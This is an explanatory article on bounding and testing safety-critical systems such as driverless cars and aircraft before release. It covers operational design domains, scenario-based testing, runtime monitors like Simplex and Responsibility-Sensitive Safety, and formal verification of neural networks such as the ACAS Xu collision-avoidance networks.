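# Bounding and Testing Safety-Critical Systems Before Release: Limits on Behaviour, Range of Scenarios and Adequacy of Tests

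## What has to be shown before a safety-critical system is released

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, reactor protection systems, infusion pumps and driverless cars. Before such a system goes into use, its makers have to convince others, usually a regulator or a customer, that it will behave acceptably in conditions it has not yet encountered. They can limit what the system can do, prove things about it mathematically, test it, and study how people work with it. Engineers have argued for decades about how much weight to give each of these methods.

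Regulators rarely require a safety-critical system to be perfect. For driverless cars in the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires freedom from "unreasonable risk", which it defines as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, so a car that sometimes crashes can still qualify. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service and its safety case. A safety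 case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

### A car approaching roadworks

Suppose a driverless car is travelling along a two-lane carriageway at dusk. A road crew has closed the right-hand lane. A slanting row of cones directs traffic left, but the old white lines still run straight ahead. A parked van half hides a worker who is about to step back towards the open lane.

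A self-driving car should operate only within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions for which its makers designed it. The draft UN rules require a manufacturer to describe the domain's geographic limits, types of road and their speed limits, weather and lighting, and other traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If a manufacturer includes roadworks by day but excludes them at night, the car must be able to recognise cones in the dark early enough to stop or turn off the road.

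The specification states precisely what the car must and must not do. It might require that the car never pass within 1.5 metres of a pedestrian and never cross a row of cones. Verification means checking that the car meets these requirements. Validation means checking that a car that meets them is safe and suitable in actual use. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, described verification as asking "Are we building the product right?" and validation as asking "Are we building the right product?" Validation is a separate check because the requirements themselves may be bad.

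A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. If the car's planned path follows the old white lines into the closed lane, that is a hazard even if the crew has gone home and no harm results. Designers often add a safety monitor, a simpler component that checks the complex one while it runs and can override it. In this example, the monitor might only measure the gap between the planned path and the nearest solid object, and brake when the gap gets too small. Designers also provide a fallback, the action that brings the system to a lower-risk state when it cannot continue safely. For a car this usually means stopping (the European regulation's term is "minimal risk manoeuvre"), though how much stopping reduces the risk depends on where the car stops and what is coming up behind it. The residual risk is the risk that remains after all design measures and tests, and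 somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

Engineers describe what happens at the cones as a scenario, a sequence of situations and actions over time. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of detail, because safety experts need to discuss scenarios in ordinary language while a test rig needs numbers:

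- A functional scenario is a description in words: a car approaches a lane closure at dusk, with a van parked beside the cones.
- A logical scenario turns the words into parameters with ranges, such as an approach speed of 30 to 110 km/h and an open lane 2.5 to 3.5 metres wide. It can also include conditions that tie parameters together (the van stands beyond the first cone) and a probability distribution for each range.
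- A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value: 70 km/h, 3 metres, and so on.

Testers can run only concrete scenarios. A test case is a concrete scenario with pass and fail criteria, a definition that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from an international standard on vehicle safety.

An operational design domain (ODD) states which conditions the system may meet, but not how often each will occur. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations the system will meet in use. Two cities could give the same car the same ODD, including roadworks and rain, but very different profiles because one of them has roadworks every spring. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) also points out that, for vehicles, a list of possible scenarios is no substitute for their probabilities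 within the ODD.

The profile matters because it affects the failure probability per scenario, which is the chance that the system fails in one scenario drawn at random from its operational profile. This probability is the sum of p(x) × f(x) over all scenarios, where p(x) is the probability of scenario x, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it does not. Suppose the car fails in one roadworks scenario in 100 and never fails anywhere else. The same software then has a failure probability of 1 in 5,000 in a city where roadworks make up one scenario in 50, and 1 in 100,000 in a city where they make up one in 1,000.

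### Why nobody can test everything

The lane closure could be described by ten parameters, with only five values for each. The values below are invented, but they are of a kind a test engineer would recognise.

| Parameter | Five values |
|---|---|
| Approach speed (km/h) | 30, 50, 70, 90, 110 |
| Width of the open lane (m) | 2.5, 2.75, 3.0, 3.25, 3.5 |
| Distance from first sign to first cone (m) | 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 |
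| Spacing of the cones (m) | 3, 6, 9, 12, 18 |
| Radius of the bend (m) | 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, straight road |
| Light | noon, low sun ahead, dusk, night with lamps, night without |
| Rain (mm per hour) | 0, 1, 5, 10, 25 |
| Old lane markings | gone, faint, patchy, clear, clear and wet |
| Gap to the vehicle in front (m) | 10, 20, 40, 80, no vehicle |
| Workers beside the lane | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 |

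Ten fives multiplied together give 5^10 = 9,765,625 concrete scenarios. Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations, combinations or code elements that the tests have exercised. A team that has run 100,000 of these scenarios has therefore covered about 1 per cent of the set. At one minute each, running the whole set on a test track would take more than 18 years non-stop. A thousand simulators running in real time would finish in a week, so the number of scenarios is not in itself the obstacle.

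In the table, only the car moves. If three other road users can each brake, accelerate, swerve left or swerve right at any one of five moments, each has 20 possibilities and the three together have 8,000, which brings the total to 78,125,000,000. The same thousand simulators would need nearly 150 years to run them all. Some of the combinations are absurd, but discarding nine in ten would still leave almost eight billion, all variations on one functional scenario. The word "concrete" had come to cover both scenarios that fix attributes and scenarios that fix whole trajectories, so *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates the two.

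Five values per parameter was also an arbitrary choice. Speed and distance are continuous, and Menzel and colleagues point out that a continuous range yields any number of concrete scenarios. A car that copes at 70 and 90 km/h may still fail at 83 km/h. More generally, Bertolino and Strigini state in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that non-exhaustive testing cannot prove that a program has no faults.

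A narrow ODD makes the problem smaller. For automated valet parking, where the car moves at no more than 30 km/h, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets out a list of basic tests. In one, testers place the smallest road user that the system can detect at up to eight spots, including behind a curve and near the foot of a ramp. The approval authority can still ask for additional scenarios.

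### Three ways a release can go wrong

The car may break its specification, for example by passing the worker at 0.9 metres when the rule requires at least 1.5. The cause could be a coding error, a loose cable, or detection software that missed an orange jacket in an image. Verification is the right way to check for such failures. It includes tests with a measured distance and a pass mark, code review, and, for some components, a mathematical proof.

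The specification may itself be wrong. Suppose it forbids crossing a solid white line. At roadworks where cones lead traffic across one, the car halts in the only open lane with a lorry close behind. The car passes every verification test, and running more of them only adds confidence in a bad rule. Validation may expose the error through trials on real roads, review by people who know how crews set out cones, and comparison with what careful human drivers do. European law recognises that a car can be dangerous even when nothing has broken. The European Commission distinguishes functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctions, from operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise without any system fault, for instance from a missed detection, fog, low sun or foreseeable misuse. This distinction is different from the one between violating a specification and having a wrong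 one, since a missed detection in fog can also make the car break a correct rule.

A specification may also omit a situation because nobody considered it. For example, a self-driving car may reach roadworks where the open lane has flooded and a foreman is beckoning it through the closed one, but its specification contains nothing about gestures from road crews. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) defines a specification as a set S of pairs (x, y), where y is an output allowed for input x. A program meets S at x if it produces some y for which (x, y) is in S. But if x appears in no pair, the program meets the specification whatever it does, so a car that drove into the foreman would not have failed under this definition.

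Evidence of such a gap has to come from outside the specification: recordings of ordinary traffic, reports of accidents and near misses (some of them at real roadworks), testers who are free to improvise, and monitoring after release. The specification will probably never be complete. Menzel and colleagues say in a footnote that they think a complete set of requirements is impossible for the higher levels of driving automation.

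Long drives in representative traffic could in principle reveal where a system breaks a rule, follows a bad rule or lacks a rule it needs, provided that someone judges each outcome by the danger it caused and not just by whether the system followed the rules. But some situations, such as a foreman beckoning beside a flooded lane, may occur only once in many millions of kilometres.

### Finding faults and estimating how often the system fails

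People test either to find faults so that programmers can remove them, or to estimate how often the system will fail in use. Frankl and colleagues call the first debug testing and the second operational testing. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) explains, for automated vehicles, that the practical difference is whether the test cases are a sample from the operational profile. A tester looking for faults chooses scenarios such as a worker behind a van, with a low sun and wet, old road markings, because the software is most likely to fail in those conditions. A tester estimating the failure probability picks scenarios at random in the proportions of real traffic, so most of them are routine.

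Finding and repairing many faults can do little to make a system more reliable. Suppose driving software has one common fault, which causes a failure in one scenario in 1,000, and twenty rare faults, each of which causes a failure in one scenario in ten million. Its failure probability is 0.001002 per scenario. A tester who finds and repairs all twenty rare faults reduces that to 0.001, an improvement of 0.2 per cent. A tester who simply runs ordinary traffic scenarios will probably hit the common fault within a few thousand of them, and repairing that fault alone reduces the failure probability to 0.000002.

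Fault hunting can still be worthwhile. Frankl and colleagues compared the two approaches by the reliability of the program after repair, and found special cases in which each did better. They acknowledge that their model treats all failures as equally bad. If the common fault makes the car stop needlessly and the rare ones kill people, the fault hunter's work may have been more valuable. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019), a paper on testing neural networks, gives other reasons to hunt for faults: a precise operational profile is often unavailable, and systems that need high reliability need their rare bugs found too.

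The disagreement over debug testing is old. In a development method called Cleanroom, programmers generally do no debug testing and rely on formal methods followed by operational tests. Frankl and colleagues report that experienced developers, such as those who write flight-control software, were alarmed by the suggestion that they give up debug testing. They also cite a critic who thought the method led to false confidence. They found that neither side had established its case by experiment.

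Many disputes about safety claims come from confusing the results of tests that look for faults with estimates of how often a system fails. Finding and fixing 400 faults does not establish a failure probability, because nobody knows how often those faults would have caused failures or what faults remain. If a car fails 30 of 100 scenarios picked for their difficulty, that does not mean it fails 30 per cent of the time on the road. A good record in ordinary traffic is weak evidence about how the car would handle a rare and lethal combination of conditions that it never met there.

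The same care applies to the accuracy figures developers quote for machine-learning systems. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) says that accuracy on a test set is an estimate of reliability in use only if the test set statistically represents the operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* cites an earlier evaluation in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2 per cent on another. On a simple weighted average, a user whose work is nine-tenths of the easier kind would see about 87 per cent accuracy, and a user with the opposite mix about 59 per cent. The evaluation's mixes were illustrative, and nobody had measured what real users ask. For a general-purpose model, that is much harder to find out than the frequency of roadworks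 in a city.

### Four questions for whoever approves the release

Before releasing a self-driving car, its developers must show what limits its behaviour regardless of what the driving software computes. A speed cap near cones, or a monitor that can brake, may work even in scenarios that no one tested.

The makers have to show how much of the range of scenarios they examined. A coverage figure depends on what they chose to count, and a failure estimate depends on the operational profile they assumed.

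Was the range complete? If the list of scenarios has no foreman in it, every percentage worked out from that list leaves him out.

The evidence for release also has to show that the people and the machine work safely together. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA, in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), lists the safety of interactions between the user and the driving system as a separate heading in the draft global rules, alongside the test environment and the safety case. European rules allow a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the car is standing still, but not to drive the car. If the car stops at the cones at the roadworks and proposes a path around them, the worker's safety depends partly on whether the operator's screen shows what is behind the van and whether the operator looks before confirming.

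## Limiting where a system operates and what it may do

Makers can shrink the testing problem by restricting the system. The table of roadworks conditions gave 9,765,625 combinations. If the makers confine the car to daylight and dusk, to 50 km/h and to rain of at most 5 mm per hour, 1,406,250 combinations remain, about one in seven. They can leave the rest untested only if the car keeps to these restrictions, so they have to show that it detects when it is about to leave its permitted conditions and then does something safe. They also have to show that an error in the driving software cannot make the car break these restrictions.

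### Writing down the operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) lists conditions and sets a limit on each. The US Department of Transportation groups the conditions under physical infrastructure, operational constraints (such as speed limits and traffic), objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones (such as school areas and construction sites). The European definition also covers features that must be absent, so a motorway system could require a road without pedestrians. Waymo's weather and freeway restrictions for its driverless taxis are examples of ODD limits.

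A limit helps only if the car can measure the condition. For a limit such as "light rain", someone must decide which sensor measures the rain and which reading counts as too much. The operational design domain (ODD) also applies to a particular function, not to the whole car. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records that the drafters of the UN guidance compromised by replacing "The ADS" (automated driving system) with "An ADS feature" in the passage on operation outside the ODD. A car with one feature for motorways and another for parking therefore has two domains, and it can leave one without entering the other.

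### Leaving the domain

Some departures from a vehicle's permitted operating conditions are easy to detect. A map and a satellite receiver show that the motorway ends in two kilometres, and a clock shows that dusk is near. Fog, spray and unfamiliar road layouts are harder, partly because fog and spray degrade the sensors that have to detect them.

How early the car has to detect that it is about to leave its operating domain depends on its speed. Suppose the domain excludes roadworks at night, and the car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the dark. With half a second to respond and gentle braking at 2 m/s², it needs 15 + 225 = 240 metres to stop, so it must recognise the cones from well beyond the reach of dipped headlights. At 50 km/h it would need about 55 metres. A careful designer triggers the fallback before the limit, for example at 4 mm of rain per hour when the domain ends at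 5 mm.

If someone is at the wheel, the fallback may be to hand over control, which has its own problems. A driverless car usually has to stop by itself, and it creates a new hazard if it stops just past a bend in the only open lane. It may also block an ambulance or stop on a level crossing. Pulling onto the hard shoulder or driving slowly to the next lay-by is often better, but both require the car to keep driving for a while despite the fault or bad weather that triggered the fallback.

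The UN rules call the end state a "mitigated risk condition". SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April 2026 proposal from the vehicle engineers' standards body, addressed the duty to report failures to reach that condition. According to its rationale, the regulatory text did not require a report when a car reached the condition but stopped in an unsafe place (a term the regulation did not define), or when conflicts occurred on the way there. Statistics on successful fallbacks could therefore include some dangerous stops. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months.

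Some systems, such as an aeroplane in flight, cannot stop. The automatic ground-collision system on the F-16 fighter therefore rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a crash. Stopping an infusion pump is a reasonable fallback if the drug is morphine, but dangerous if the drug is maintaining the patient's blood pressure.

### A simple component supervising a complex one

The operational design domain (ODD) limits where a system operates. Designers also need to limit what the system does there, ideally in a way that holds even when nobody can verify the main software. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives two examples of components that nobody can fully verify: an aircraft's flight guidance system, which is too complex for the highest certification level but steers an autopilot certified to that level, and a hospital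 patient who can press a button to release more morphine.

Sha's solution, the Simplex architecture, pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. In his example, a fast but unverified program sorts a list. A small verified guard lets the program reorder items but not add, change or delete any, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, so developers can replace that program without redoing the proof.

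In physical control, a monitor often cannot check whether a command is correct, but it can check whether the simple controller could recover from the resulting state. Simplex rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest, even though they may be incorrect. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes Simplex more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

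Engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault they assume is possible.

Designers of automated vehicles use an architecture closely related to Simplex, called doer/checker/fallback. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a doer that turns sensor data into a proposed path and a separate checker that examines the doer's intermediate and final outputs. A selector then approves the proposal, rejects it or switches to the fallback.

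Aviation has a standard for limiting system behaviour, ASTM F3269, from ASTM International. Its scope has grown, judging by the titles listed in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The 2017 practice covered methods to "safely bound flight behavior" of unmanned aircraft containing complex functions, while the 2021 practice covers aircraft systems generally and names run-time assurance as the method.

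According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), run-time assurance requires engineers to assure the monitor, the switch and the alternative function to a higher level than the complex function, and to give the monitor trustworthy inputs. They therefore need to choose the boundary of the complex function carefully. If the monitor falls inside it, they must either accept a monitor no better assured than the software it checks, which defeats the purpose, or assure everything inside to the monitor's standard, which costs more.

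### One control cycle

Suppose, using invented figures, that the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary van and runs ten control cycles a second. Its fallback is to brake at 4 m/s², which stops it in 50 metres, and the designer adds a margin of 2 metres.

1. The sensors measure the car's speed and its surroundings. The monitor has its own radar, which puts the van 54 metres ahead.
2. The doer identifies the objects around the car, predicts their movements and plans a path. It has misread the van as moving, so it proposes to hold the speed.
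3. The monitor works out where the proposal leads. In a tenth of a second the car will cover 2 metres, leaving 52, which is just enough for the fallback.
4. The selector passes the proposal on, and the car holds its speed.
5. In the next cycle the radar reads 52 metres and the doer repeats its proposal. This time only 50 metres would remain, so the selector discards the proposal and applies the fallback.
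6. The car brakes and stops 2 metres short of the van. The log keeps the inputs, the rejected proposal and the decision for later analysis.

The monitor didn't have to identify the van or the cause of the doer's error, but it had to act while the fallback could still succeed. If it had waited until the gap was too small, the vehicle would have hit the van even with correct braking.

### A minimum following distance

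If the vehicle ahead is moving, the monitor needs a rule for how much space to leave. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of such rules, came from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that no car can rule out every accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it. They aim for a car that never causes an accident and that allows for reasonable mistakes by others. Their rule against hitting someone from behind sets this minimum distance:

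d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

If the result is negative, the distance is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and then it brakes at b_r or more. The front car brakes at b_f or less. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance.

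In one example, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 s, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and it then brakes at no less than 4 m/s². The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 m/s before it starts to brake. It then needs another 124 metres to stop, while the front car stops in about 56, so the minimum gap is about 83 metres. If the designers can rely on the rear car to brake at 6 m/s² or more, the gap falls to about 42 metres.

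When the gap becomes smaller than d, the rear car must make a "proper response". It must start braking by at least b_r within the time ρ and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, provided that the front car neither brakes harder than b_f nor reverses. The proof works because the gap must become unsafe before any collision, and at that moment the rear car still has room to stop. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as a set of rules, with a mathematical theorem that following them prevents collisions. Showing that a particular controller obeys the rules takes a further proof, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses RSS as a case study in that kind of formal verification.

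The rule restricts the driving software only when the gap is unsafe. The monitor considers each neighbouring car separately, works out the highest acceleration the rule allows given that car, and takes the lowest of these figures, so it need not consider every combination of movements.

Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars 4.5 metres long all kept the 83-metre gap at 30 m/s, a lane would carry about 1,230 of them an hour, against 2,330 with the 42-metre gap. Assuming that the car in front could stop instantly would require a gap of 139 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and want regulators to set the parameters.

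### Keeping the state in a safe set

RSS is about traffic. Control engineers have a more general tool, the control barrier function. They choose a function h of the system's state that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. The rule then permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the action and α is a positive constant. (More general versions replace αh with another increasing function of h.) Far from the edge, h may fall quickly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe set and always obeys the rule therefore stays there.

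For a car approaching a parked van, let h be the distance to the van. The distance shrinks at the car's speed, so the rule becomes that the speed must not exceed α times the distance. With α = 0.5 per second, the car may do 30 m/s at 60 metres and 10 m/s at 20 metres. No ordinary car could follow this limit down from 30 m/s, because it would need an initial deceleration of 15 m/s². With α = 0.2 per second, the initial deceleration is a manageable 6 m/s², and the car has to start slowing at 150 metres.

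A car 20 metres from a wall at 30 m/s has not hit anything, but no available action can prevent a crash. Designers therefore have to find a smaller set of states that the system can stay within despite the limits of its brakes or engines. Finding this set is the main difficulty of the method, and it is hard for a system with many state variables.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoided computing the whole set in advance. Their filter repeatedly simulates a fixed backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. It records h, the smaller of two margins: the smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path, and the margin by which the manoeuvre ends in a state known to be safe. The filter then blends the pilot's command with the backup command, rather than checking the inequality above directly. The backup command has a weight of e^(−βh),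 where β is a constant. This weight is 5 per cent when βh is 3, 37 per cent when βh is 1, and 100 per cent at the edge, where h is 0.

The researchers tested the filter on a modified F-16 in September 2024, with a level 180-degree turn as the backup manoeuvre. A pilot on board deliberately flew towards an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and the boundary of a closed airspace. The aircraft completed all 14 test points and stayed within the altitude and airspace limits. It exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g because its actuators behaved in a more complicated way than in the simplified model behind the filter. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The mathematical guarantee holds for the model, which treats the aircraft as a point mass in still air. The 14 prescribed tests are too few to show how often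 the filter would fail in service.

### Where the limits fail

The monitor in the control-cycle example had its own radar. If it had read the doer's list of objects instead, it would have used the same wrong speed for the van and approved every command up to the impact. The following-distance proof would not have helped, because it assumes the measured positions and speeds are correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore propose using at least two independent sensing subsystems to detect each object. Even separate sensors can fail together, for instance in heavy spray.

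Another approach is to monitor the object detector for signs that it has missed something. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a monitor on the internal signals of a neural network that finds road users in laser-scanner data. They tested it on 6,019 frames of recorded driving, in 918 of which the network had missed at least one road user in a strip ahead of the car. When set to catch 95 per cent of those frames, the monitor also raised false alarms on 76 per cent of the others, which is about 3,900 false alarms in 50 minutes of driving, or more than one a second. When set to catch half of the faulty frames, it still raised false alarms on 24 per cent of the others. The researchers present the monitor as a lightweight supporting signal, not as a safety measure on its own, and these false-alarm rates are too high for it to trigger emergency stops.

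Monitors that predict collisions also raise many false alarms. *EvoEye* (2026) compared several in a simulator on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Of 75 test runs in which other cars cut in on a motorway, 25 ended in a collision. A learned monitor gave warnings in all 25, typically 4.2 seconds ahead. But it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 harmless runs, so only 37 per cent of the runs with an alarm ended in a collision. The researchers had set its threshold to misjudge about 5 per cent of safe frames, and with more than 400 frames in a run, that rate produces an alarm in nearly every run. With a stricter threshold, the monitor raised false alarms in 30 runs but missed four collisions. It also had an advantage because the researchers trained and tested it on the same kinds of scenario.

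An RSS check in the same experiment did worse. It raised an alarm in only 3 of the 25 collision runs, each time on frames with no collision in the next three seconds. This is odd, because a vehicle must get unsafely close to a car before hitting it. The theorem behind RSS is sound, so the fault probably lay in the check's inputs, settings or alarm threshold.

False alarms are hard to count in service. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and that the result depends on how they model the other road users. They also found that logs that record failures without separating false alarms from misses can lead even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

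A monitor with perfect sensors can still fail if its assumptions about vehicles are wrong. In the RSS example, if the rear car keeps its 83 metres but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed maximum of 8, the rear car hits it at about 34 km/h in the worst case. If the makers assumed their own car would brake at 6 m/s² and set the gap at 42 metres, but a wet road allows only 4, the impact speed is about 65 km/h. Regulators could reduce the first risk by choosing a higher value for the front car's braking, though this would lengthen the gaps. Reducing the second requires a car that can detect how slippery the road is.

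A monitor also enforces only the requirements its designers specified. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes faults that make a vehicle skip a required checkpoint while still driving safely, which a monitor that checks only driving safety would not stop. It proposes rejecting any command that would take the vehicle out of either the set of safe driving states or the set of states from which it can still complete its mission. However, each added goal makes the monitor more complex. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* warns that a monitor that has to decide under uncertainty may itself need machine learning, and would then be at least as hard to assure as the software it supervises.

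An undetected exit from the ODD undermines all these protections, because the designers chose the braking figures, sensor settings and fallback for conditions inside the domain. European rules on driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, allow for the possibility that such a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions, and the driver is expected to remain in control throughout. A driverless car has nobody to notice that the fog has thickened, so its makers have to test it in some of the conditions they excluded, at least enough to show that it recognises them. This extra testing offsets part of the work that the restrictions were meant to avoid.

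## Proving that behaviour stays within limits for every input in a range

A test shows what a system does with one input, whereas formal verification gives a mathematical proof that covers every input in a set, including those no tester would think to try. The difference matters most when failures occupy a tiny part of the range. Suppose a component takes two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and fails only inside a square patch 0.001 wide. The patch is one four-millionth of the range, so a million random tests have a 78 per cent chance of missing it. A correct verification tool may run out of time on this component, but it will never return a proof that it is free of failures.

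A proof needs a model of the system, a specification and a set of inputs. In the proof behind the minimum following distance, the model was two cars with limits on their braking, the specification was that they never collide, and the inputs were every combination of speeds and gaps that starts out safe. For a neural network, the model can be the network itself, because its developers can inspect all the numbers that determine its output.

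### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. It has two internal units and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

The function max(0, z) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It is active and outputs z when z is positive, and is otherwise inactive and outputs 0. The task is to prove that y is below 3 for every allowed input.

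The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. No input gives y = 4, because h1 reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and h2 reaches 2 only when x2 is −1. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units depending on the same x2.

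Most modern tools carry straight-line formulas through the network instead of plain intervals. For z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) never exceeds z/2 + 1. Adding this bound for the two units cancels the x2 terms and leaves y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. This still doesn't quite prove the claim that y is below 3. Both calculations are examples of bound propagation, in which the tool computes bounds for one layer and uses them to bound the next.

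To get further, the tool splits the problem according to whether each unit is active:

- If h1 is inactive, y equals h2, which is at most 2.
- If h1 is active and h2 is inactive, y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
- If both are active, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.

The true maximum is therefore 2, and the claim holds. This procedure, called branch and bound, computes a bound, stops if the bound is tight enough to prove the claim, and otherwise splits the problem and repeats the process on each part. Here it settled the first case without splitting on whether h2 was active, so it needed three cases instead of four. If the claim had been that y is below 1.5, the search would have found a counterexample such as x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where y is 2.

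A tool can also split the input ranges and check each resulting box separately. Cutting the range of x2 into four equal slices lets plain interval arithmetic prove that y is at most 2.5. This works well for networks with few inputs. Ten slices for each of five inputs make 100,000 boxes, but a small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and even halving each range would produce far too many boxes to check.

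Splitting on units also quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. A network with n units has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive units, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10^90. Deeper networks also tend to have looser bounds, because the slack in one layer feeds into the next. In practice, many units never need a split, because the bounds show that they stay active or stay inactive over the whole input set. For example, if x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.4 and 0.4, both units in the example network are always active and y is 2·x1. Small input sets leave fewer units to split, so they are much easier to verify than large ones.

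### The collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied these ideas to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's advice came from a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which was a concern because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. As a possible replacement, developers trained 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

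Their algorithm, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It lets a unit's output disagree with its input, then repairs the disagreement, and splits on a unit only after repeated repairs. The researchers found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

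They checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
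| The advice is consistent within a particular region (six properties) | 1 for each | 4 proved, 1 refuted, 1 timed out |

One proof about a single network took 50 hours. The 35 refutations in the second row revealed a bad specification. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the engineers decided that this was acceptable. The refutation in the last row revealed a real fault. With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the network should have advised "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. For one input it gave different advice, and so did not match the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

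Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They did not establish whether following the advice would prevent collisions. Whether that turn is sharp enough depends on how both aircraft move.

### What verification tools can do now

Researchers compare their tools each year in VNN-COMP, a competition whose organisers run every tool on computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of them.

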